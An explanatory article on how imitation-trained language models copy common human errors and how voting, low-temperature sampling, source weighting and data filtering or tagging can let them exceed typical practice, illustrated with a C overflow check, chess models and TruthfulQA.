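# Training models to exceed the typical practice found in their data

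## What typical practice is and why models copy it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn most of what they can do by predicting text that people wrote. They pick up people's habits along with their skills, including some habits that specialists know are bad. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a model to do better than the typical practitioner in its data. Whether such a method can work depends a good deal on the kind of mistake the practitioners make.

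A C programmer who needs memory for n records of 16 bytes each commonly multiplies n by 16 and requests that many bytes. On a 32-bit machine, 268,435,457 records take slightly more bytes than the size type can hold, so the product wraps round to 16. The program receives a 16-byte block and then writes millions of records past the end of it, which an attacker who controls n can exploit. One comparison before the multiplication prevents this. Security guides have recommended it for decades, but plenty of published code still leaves it out.

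Doctors frequently prescribe antibiotics for acute bronchitis, a cough usually caused by a virus. Antibiotics do nothing against viruses, and guidelines advise against them for otherwise healthy adults with bronchitis. Office memos commonly open with the background and leave the request for the last paragraph. Editors advise putting the request first, because many readers stop early.

The line of C, the prescription and the memo are all *demonstrations*, which are training examples of someone doing a task. *Typical practice*, or the *modal answer*, is the most common answer or action among the people who produced the data. The *standard* is the measure used to judge whether an answer is good, and it does not depend on how many people give that answer.

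### The imitation objective

Imitation training uses only the demonstrations. The model receives a context x (the code so far, the patient's symptoms, the first half of the memo) and assigns a probability to every possible continuation y. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person actually wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the data, which is called the cross-entropy.

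Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out where this leads when the data comes from many people. Suppose k demonstrators contribute equally, and demonstrator i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the lowest cross-entropy belongs to the mixture of the demonstrators:

f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

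This follows from the standard identity that a model's cross-entropy equals the entropy of the mixture, which training cannot change, plus the model's divergence from the mixture. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the mixture.

Suppose seven of ten programmers omit the overflow check and three include it. A model that omits the check 70% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that includes the check 99% of the time writes safer code but receives a penalty of 3.23, about five times as high, and this penalty is the only measure that training uses.

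Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of an answer with a separate reward, r(x, y), which the training loss does not contain. If computers changed so that the check caused crashes and leaving it out was safe, training on the same ten programmers would still produce the same model.

A model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of its demonstrators earns the average of their rewards, so it cannot outperform the best demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where all demonstrators answer the same range of questions equally often and the model samples its answers in proportion to their probability. With low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, it can outperform the best demonstrator in some conditions.

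The result is consistent with the aims of imitation learning, an older field that trains robots and game-playing programs on recorded behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that such a program is not in general meant to outperform its expert, and that flawed experts can pass on their errors. Calling every chatbot an average of the internet would still go too far. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists that phrase among the slogans that capture something real about these systems but mistake it for the whole. The model in the example produces a mixture of answers rather than an average one, since it writes the check three times in ten. Finished chatbots have also had further training with other signals.

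### Independent and shared errors

An *independent error* differs from one demonstrator to the next, like a mistyped variable name or a miscopied dose. A *shared error* appears in most of the demonstrations, like the missing overflow check. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in a single demonstration, but they have very different effects when many demonstrations are combined.

When errors are independent, the right answer can be the most common one even if most answers are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with a large set of invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom had a 20% chance of holding the true version of a fact and otherwise held a random false one, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on these experts' paragraphs. The model's most probable answer was right for more than 80% of the facts, because the false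 versions were spread over many alternatives while the true versions were all the same. They acknowledge that outside a simulation non-experts often hold the same misconception, so nobody can count on this effect.

More demonstrators do not help with a shared error. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the limit as a theorem about majority voting. Let S be the shared circumstances of a question and p(S) the chance that any one voter is right in those circumstances. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Where p(S) stays above one half, correlation between voters only slows things down, though it can slow them a lot: at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. (With many possible answers the right one needs only to be the most common, which is how 20% sufficed in the simulation.)

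Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that, on questions models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six science questions, out of 198, on which four models all agreed on a wrong answer. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, and each came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models applied, rather than from arithmetic slips, which would have produced different wrong answers.

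### What counts as better

A common answer is an error only by some standard, and somebody has to set that standard. For code, the language specification defines what a program does, and the bodies that publish secure-coding rules decide which constructions count as faults. A programmer can still object that the overflow check adds a line and protects nothing where n never exceeds 100. For medicine, professional societies and health agencies write guidelines, mostly from clinical trials. For writing, editors, teachers and prize juries all claim some authority, but readers often disagree with them, and no trial settles the matter.

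Experts can share an error too. Doctors long attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A panel of specialists in 1975 would have marked the old explanation as correct. Even after standards change, the training data still contains earlier text that recommends the old treatment. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses separate categories for answers that kept superseded guidance and answers that mixed it with the new guidance.

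Even with an agreed standard, saying a model "surpassed its training data" can mean several things. Suppose five people answer 100 questions. On 60 of them, each person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes differ enough that the most common answer is always right. On the other 40, four people give the same wrong answer to each question, and the fifth, a specialist, is right on 30.

| What the model has to beat or match | Score out of 100 |
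|---|---|
| The average demonstrator | 48 |
| The modal answer | 60 |
| The best demonstrator | 72 |
| A model trained on correct labels (assumed figure) | 95 |

A model that samples from the mixture scores 48. Always giving the most common answer raises the score to 60 without any new information. Counting answers can't raise it further, because the most common answer is wrong on the last 40 questions. The order of the rows depends on the questions. On the 60 ordinary questions alone, the modal answer scores 60 and the best person 42, so a model can beat every demonstrator and still do no better than typical practice. Matching a model trained on correct labels is a separate standard, which measures how much the flawed data lowered performance.

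### TruthfulQA

If imitation training copies shared errors, a model that fits its data better should repeat them more often. To test this prediction in *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, across 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. They call a false answer with high probability in the training text an *imitative falsehood*.

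The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, while a human participant with internet access reached 94%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

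Lin and colleagues had used the largest GPT-3 to select many of the questions, discarding those it consistently got right, so its poor score was partly a result of the selection. But the GPT-Neo/J family, which played no part in the selection, showed the same trend. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. Small models had an advantage partly because vague answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, but larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness didn't help.

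The standard was literal truth, roughly as in a scientific article or Wikipedia, so a claim true only within astrology counted as false. One outside checker disagreed with about 6% of the reference answers and another with about 7%, too few to explain the gap between the models and the human.

### Later models

The trend did not last. In January 2025 the benchmark's makers published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which introduced a version with two options per question and judged that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. The most capable models now often scored highest. Scores seemed to rise with size even among base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that the later training, much of it on human ratings, accounted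 for a good part of the improvement.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models. In most families, truthfulness fell as reasoning scores rose, up to some model size, and beyond that size the two rose together. This turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters. Families trained on carefully selected data, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no fall at any size tested. That is consistent with the data causing the fall, although Amin could not fully separate data selection from other changes in training. The turning points do not fit easily with the 2021 result, in which GPT-3 was still becoming less truthful at 175 billion parameters, but Amin did not test GPT-3.

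All these scores call for some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The replacement version also gives clues to the true answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier using six surface features, such as whether an answer opens with a negation, picks out true answers 68.9% of the time without seeing a question. Removing the worst pairs left the ranking of 14 open models largely intact, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

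Other tests of widely held errors have had mixed results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 myths. The models endorsed between 8% and 24% of them, compared with 51% and 63% in the human results used for comparison. But when each model had to write a passage defending a myth and then answer with that passage in its context, endorsement rose to 65% for one model and 51% for another.

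*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) found the opposite for 28 statements about autism: three models erred 44.8% of the time, and 178 Spanish participants erred 36.2% of the time. The comparison is weak because it scored people by a cut-off on a five-point scale and models by percentage agreement. The paper's item-by-item human error rates also average about 22% on the myths and 28% on the facts, so the overall average cannot be 36.2%.

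A model can correct a common error and still follow it in the same reply. *MedRedFlag* (2026) used 100 real patient questions that rest on a false assumption. GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of them, but in 73% it also gave the information the patient had asked for, as if the assumption were true.

Correcting a shared error requires information that the demonstrations don't contain. For the missing overflow check, this could come from several sources. A security expert can judge which programmers' versions are worth keeping. A more capable model may have already learned the rule in earlier training, so even poor labels might get it to apply the rule. Someone who can't write the best version may still be able to compare a weak version with a weaker one, and training can use the difference between them. A test program can also call the function with n set to 268,435,457 and record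 whether it crashes.

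## How far plain imitation can exceed its sources

Imitation training can produce a model that outperforms every person in its data, even with no expert, test program or other outside signal. Zhang and colleagues call this *transcendence*. Let R(f) be the average reward that a demonstrator or a model f earns on a set of test questions. A model f̂ trained on demonstrators f₁ to f_k achieves transcendence if

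R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

The model has to beat the best single demonstrator over the whole test. It can do this without beating the best person on any one question or giving an answer that nobody in the data gave.

### Low-temperature sampling as a vote

If every demonstrator contributes equally to every question, a perfect imitator earns only the demonstrators' average reward under normal sampling, in which the model gives each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. It therefore never achieves transcendence.

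Developers can change how the model samples after training, through a setting called the *temperature*, τ. In its usual form, the temperature raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one:

p_τ(y|x) = p(y|x)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′|x)^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Always choosing that answer is called *greedy sampling*. An imitator's most likely answer is the one its demonstrators gave most often, so sampling at a low temperature amounts to taking a vote among them.

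Suppose 100 programmers attempt the same problem. Forty are right, and the other 60 make 20 different mistakes, with three people making each one. The correct answer has a probability of 0.40 and each mistake has a probability of 0.03. If the 60 all made the same mistake instead, that mistake would have a probability of 0.60. The table gives the chance that the model answers correctly.

| Temperature | 20 different mistakes | One shared mistake |
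|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal sampling) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 16% |
| Close to 0 (greedy sampling) | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes every mistake when the mistakes differ, and every correct answer when they are the same.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model achieves transcendence at a low enough temperature exactly when its greedy version beats the best demonstrator. This can happen even with a single demonstrator, who usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random. The random answers are spread evenly over all the possibilities, so the right answer remains the most probable, and the model outperforms the demonstrator by choosing it more consistently.

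In another case, specialists are always right in their own field and guess at random outside it. With ten specialists and 100 possible answers, the correct answer to a legal question has a probability of 0.109, nearly all of it from the lawyer. Each wrong answer has a probability of 0.009, so greedy sampling chooses the correct one. But real people rarely guess at random outside their field. If just two of the nine non-lawyers shared a false belief about the law, that belief would have a probability of 0.207, and greedy sampling would choose it instead.

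### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters each. The games came from about a billion played on lichess.org in 2023. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received the moves and results as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

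Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its sources.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the 1000 model and compared each low-temperature move with 100 moves sampled normally from the same position. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits a common pattern among weaker players, who play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder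 in different ways, a vote among them removes the blunders. The model still played modest chess, matching Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% with normal sampling.

To explain the failure of the third model, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, while a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. They looked for evidence in the variety of moves that people played in the same position, using normalised entropy:

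H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players choose every legal move equally often. Its average fell as the rating limit rose, so the data for the third model was the least varied.

This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The measurement covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Most positions after move 16 occur only once, so it leaves out much of the middle of the game. Low entropy also shows only that players tend to agree on a move, which could be good or bad. Finally, all three models had 50 million parameters. If that was only enough for play at about 1500, the first two models would have stopped there and the third would have had no room to improve.

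Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which five labellers, each with their own errors, sorted data into ten classes. The trained model beat the best labeller when the labellers differed enough and the temperature was low. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can exceed its sources. One is voting, which they call *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model gives the answers of whichever people know the subject. In *skill generalisation*, it combines facts from different people into an answer that none of them could give.

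They studied all three with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "The birthplace of A is B". They took the graph's structure from Wikidata, a public database, but replaced the names with fictional ones so that the models could not already have learned the facts. Each simulated expert had its own copy of the graph, with some facts made false by swapping the true name for another of the same type, such as a different country. The models were trained on text from these copies and tested on completing true facts.

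The simulation with 100 experts tested denoising. The model's accuracy of over 80% depended on greedy sampling. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

Selection can work even with normal sampling. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor produce all the training data, and the test has equal numbers of legal and medical questions. Each is right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both fields, the model also scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor writes 80% of the medical text, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because the two people no longer contribute equally to every question.

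Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts, a and b, as a theorem. Let r_a(x) be the average reward of a's answers to question x, and g(a|x) the share of the training answers to x that come from a. Transcendence with normal sampling requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where E is the average over the test questions. On the whole, people must write more often about what they know. The proof takes two steps. The model differs from expert a only where it gives b's answers instead, so to beat a it needs E[g(b|x) × (r_b(x) − r_a(x))] > 0. Beating b requires the same with the letters exchanged, and adding the two inequalities gives the theorem.

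The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is right on 90% of legal and 80% of medical questions, and the doctor on 60% and 90%. If each writes 60% of the text in their own field, the condition holds, but the model averages 82% across the two fields, while the lawyer alone averages 85%.

In their selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert different levels of knowledge in them. Overall, an expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. A parameter α set how closely experts kept to the areas they knew. An expert with accuracy s in an area wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, an expert with 90% accuracy in one area and 5% in another was 18 times as likely to write down a fact from the first. At α = 0.8, the ratio was slightly under four. The model's accuracy rose with α and came close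 to 100% with enough experts.

Abreu and colleagues present selection as the way to overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. Their simulation does not fully test this, because it drew each expert's false facts separately, so wrong answers were still spread over many alternatives.

The missing overflow check from the C example shows how the condition can fail. Security specialists write much of the text that explains integer overflow but little of the code that requests memory, which comes from programmers of all kinds. So a model trained on both could plausibly explain the danger well when asked and still leave the check out of its own code.

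Developers can also build selection into a model. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess system made of several models, each fine-tuned on one grandmaster's games, and a learned component that sets how much each model contributes at a given point. The system scored up to 3 points higher than a single model made by averaging the same models' parameters. On the same scale, the individual models scored between 57.8 and 65.6. The system also beat versions whose component models were trained on randomly mixed games. However, the developers had sorted the games by player beforehand, and most training text does not come sorted this way.

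Abreu and colleagues tested generalisation with questions that take two steps, like naming the capital of the country where someone was born. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples. In each example, one expert knew both steps, whereas the test questions combined facts from different experts. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the two-step questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations occur together. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

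Generalisation could in principle correct a shared error. A C manual gives the largest value the size type can hold. A model that combined this limit with arithmetic could work out that n × 16 can exceed it and that the check is therefore necessary, even if no programmer in its data had written one. The low scores without written steps suggest that a model will often miss such a connection if it goes straight to the code.

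### Whether training favours true answers

In the calculations so far, a true answer has no advantage over an equally common false one. Training might give it one, because a few rules generate all the correct answers to a set of arithmetic problems, whereas a model can only memorise random mistakes one at a time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would give each solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59%. When they all followed a single false rule, the correct solution received 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions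 being slightly shorter. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution received about 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent false rule.

These percentages compare the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. Comparing it with only the wrong solution in the data would have given 77.6% instead of 59%. A model that cannot predict which random error will appear splits its probability among many of them, so the correct solution is easily more probable than any single error. Voting works because of the same splitting, which does not require the model to prefer the truth. The splitting also affects what the models write. With greedy sampling, the models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule.

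When the false rule was more common than the truth, the model usually favored it. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. In one contrary result, a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution was as common as the truth, yet the model preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The models tested were also much smaller than commercial models, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

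Frequency also matters in ordinary pretraining. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through its training and found that the more often a fact appeared in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. This pattern emerged early and strengthened during training.

### Whether models favour reliable sources

A vote that counts all sources equally wastes information if some of them are usually right. Developers can label documents by quality, but a model might also learn from the text itself which sources deserve more weight.

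*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a small effect of this kind. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking an alias to a name. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood for two sources. Statements with one tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, but without matching questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag.

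The difference was larger in bigger models and became noticeable at about one billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a tag that was new to it than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with the other findings, and the researchers could not explain it.

Ordinary features of writing can take the place of tags. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles, with the same number of texts for each version. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave the newspaper-style version more probability than the social-media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and more than the novel-style version in 63.9%. It gave correctly spelled versions more probability than misspelled ones in 59.5%. In a separate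 family of models, the tendency to favor newspaper style grew with model size.

Li and colleagues traced these preferences to agreement with the rest of the data. They attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added texts that supported one group nine times as often as the other. The model came to prefer the better-supported group, even for people on whom the two groups had equal support. The same method reversed the preference for the style of newspapers over that of novels.

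Agreement with other texts is a good guide to reliability when errors are independent, because careless sources contradict everyone else. When most sources share an error, the careful source is the one that disagrees. A model might still follow that source if it had gained enough weight, by agreeing with the majority on other subjects, to outweigh the larger number of texts that repeat the error. Li and colleagues compared styles only with equal numbers of texts, so their results do not show whether this would happen.

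Other evidence suggests that the weight is small. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They made versions that cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The model adopted the false claims to the same extent in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. None of the documents argued for the true claim, so this was a weaker test of source preference than a direct conflict between texts.

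Repetition can also override models' preference for more credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) put two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing into a prompt and attributed each to a source. Of 13 models, 11 favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the choice. The experiment concerns information in a prompt, and training may work differently, but it shows the same conflict between the quality of a source and how often a claim appears.

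### The surprisingly popular vote

Some voting methods can recover a correct answer that only a minority gives. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed one in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

A standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore receives more votes than the group predicted.

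The same could happen with the overflow check. Suppose 60 of 100 programmers think the check is unnecessary and predict that 90% of programmers would agree. The other 40 think it is necessary, but they have read plenty of other people's code and predict that 80% would call it unnecessary. On average, the programmers predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86% would call it unnecessary, which leaves 14% calling it necessary. The actual figure is 40%, so the method chooses "necessary" even though it is the minority answer.

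The method's guarantee holds only if people share the same background assumptions and differ only in the evidence they have seen. The method can fail when a minority is wrong but knows it is a minority. Suppose 5 people in 100 believe the moon landings were faked and predict that 5% of people agree with them, while the other 95 predict 2%. The average prediction is 2.15%, but the actual share is 5%, so "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer.

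The extra information is the set of predictions, which demonstrations don't normally include. A line of C without the check shows what one programmer did, but not what that programmer thought others would do. A 60 to 40 split looks the same from the answers alone whether the majority or the minority is right.

Some training text describes what other people do. An author who writes that programmers often forget the overflow check records both the common practice and the better one. But imitation training treats that sentence like any other text to predict, and code without the check remains far more common in the data.

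## Filtering, tagging and rewriting data with expert judgement

A specialist who reads programmers' code can see which versions include the overflow check, and model developers can use that judgement to change the training data. They can discard the poor examples, label them, or have a model rewrite them. All three methods depend on whether the specialist, or a program used instead, detects the mistake.

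### From expert scores to a filtered corpus

Specialists cannot read billions of pages, so they score a sample. Developers train a small classifier to predict those scores and run it over the whole corpus. They then keep only the documents above a threshold, or keep everything and give higher-scoring documents more weight.

Many large projects replace the specialists with a language model. A well-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face released in 2024. According to *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 410,000 pages (450,000 in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025) from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). A linear regression learned to predict these scores, and only documents that rounded to 3 or more stayed in the collection. The human judgement in such a system lies mostly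 in the prompt, which lists the criteria for the model to apply.

Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than pretraining, so people can choose them by hand. *LIMA* (2023), from Meta and several universities, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The paper argued that the model had gained nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that the examples mainly taught it which style of answer to give.

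### The arithmetic of a filter

Let p be the share of good examples in the data, t the rate at which the filter passes good examples, and f the rate at which it passes bad ones. After filtering, the share of good examples is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table starts from data in which one example in ten is good.

| The judges | Good examples passed (t) | Bad examples passed (f) | Good share after filtering |
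|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the mistake | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Do not notice the mistake | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Think the mistake is correct | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |

The second row covers experts who make the same mistake and filters that measure something else, such as educational value. A clear, well-organised C tutorial can be highly educational even if it leaves out the overflow check. The third row describes what a panel of stomach specialists in 1975 might have done to early evidence that bacteria cause ulcers.

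The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a filter multiplies the odds of a good example by t/f. In the first row, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1. A second filter with the same rates and independent errors would raise them to 9 to 1, so 90% of the examples would be good. Running the same classifier twice helps much less, because the bad documents that passed the first time will pass again.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) took a corpus already selected by a quality classifier and used the same classifier again to keep the top-scoring 70%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests rose only from 55.7 to 56.0.

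With greedy sampling, a filter only has to make the right answer more common than any single wrong one. If all the bad examples contain the same mistake, t/f must exceed (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of good examples before filtering, and t and f are the fractions of good and bad examples the filter keeps. For example, if three programmers in ten write the overflow check, a filter that keeps 90% of the code with the check and 35% of the code without it is just good enough. It raises the share of code with the check from 30% to 52%, so greedy sampling produces the check.

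Repeated rounds of training can work with even weaker outside help, according to a theorem in Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), *Escaping Collapse*. In each round, the current model answers every prompt several times, and a quality test keeps a correct answer if there is one. An outside source then answers the prompts the model failed on, and the next model trains on all the data so far. The outside source needs to be right on only a fixed share β of the prompts it receives, and nobody has to know which of its answers are right. By round n, the model has at least a β chance of answering correctly on all but a fraction of about (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹ of the prompts. At β = 10%, that fraction is below 1% by round 45.

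The theorem assumes that the quality test never makes a mistake (f = 0 for the filter). It also assumes that the outside source reaches β on any set of prompts, including the hard ones left over from earlier rounds. If everyone outside makes the same error on those prompts, β is zero and the process stalls.

### What quality classifiers select

Another common kind of classifier needs no scores. Developers collect a small reference set of good documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and train the classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. A page's score is the probability that it came from the reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*), examined what this score measures. If p_H(x) is the probability of document x in the reference set and p_L(x) its probability on the web, an ideal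 classifier gives

s(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_L(x))

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a type of page that makes up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the web would score 0.33. A type that makes up 0.2% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web would score 0.95, although it is ten times rarer in the reference set. High scores therefore go to pages that are unusual for the web, and these pages may not be typical of the reference set.

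Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered to different degrees. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as filtering became stricter. But the models often became worse at predicting the reference documents, and with two of the reference sets, strict filtering left them worse at this than no filtering.

In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a reference set to select the top 20% of a web corpus, and a model trained on this selection reached 50.1%. They then used the selection as a new reference set to filter the corpus again, and a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad data, and that a small set of excellent documents is more useful for training a filter than for training a model. Part of the difference between the two scores could come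 from keeping 1% instead of 20%.

Classifiers can also mistake style for quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, 2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. On each of three classifiers, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed a threshold of 3 even though their originals had scored 2 or less.

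Some of the error came from the language model that produced the training scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 documents by the same criteria, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This probably overstates the usual difference, since the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting. Still, a page that recommends an outdated treatment in the style of an encyclopedia would have a good chance of passing such a filter.

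One remedy is to choose the reference documents by their effect on a trained model instead of their appearance. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on small models for phones and other devices, assumes that documents which improve a model in training also make good examples for a classifier. The filter then depends on the tests used to measure improvement, so if a test's answer key contains a shared error, the filter will tend to select for it.

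### Losing rare but useful material

The first filter in the table keeps 18% of the data and discards a tenth of the good examples. The loss matters more when it is concentrated in one kind of example. Suppose code for medical devices makes up 1% of the good code and, because it looks unusual, a filter passes 20% of it but 90% of the rest. Its share of the remaining good code falls to 0.2%.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) attributes the problem to the reference sets, which are unlikely to contain every kind of good document. The losses include text in dialect or colloquial language, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that scores also differ widely between subject areas, with science among the highest of 26. A developer building a model for a low-scoring subject would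 lose much of the relevant data.

Bad examples can also contain useful information. A program with a missing overflow check may be the only public example of how to use some library, so deleting it to remove the mistake would also lose that information.

### Tagging

Developers can avoid this loss by keeping all the data and marking each part as good or bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this method, called *conditional training*, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a special "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on its score. The model learned to predict the text that followed each marker. To get good text from the trained model, the researchers put the "good" marker at the start of the prompt.

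The arithmetic for tagging is the same as for filtering. After a "good" marker, an ideal imitator reproduces the mixture of examples that received that marker, so the chance of a good answer is pt/(pt + (1 − p)f). With the first filter in the table, the chance is 50% after "good" and 1.2% after "bad". Tagging therefore cannot correct a mistake that the scorer doesn't recognise. Unlike filtering, though, it lets the model learn grammar, facts and programming techniques from the examples marked "bad".

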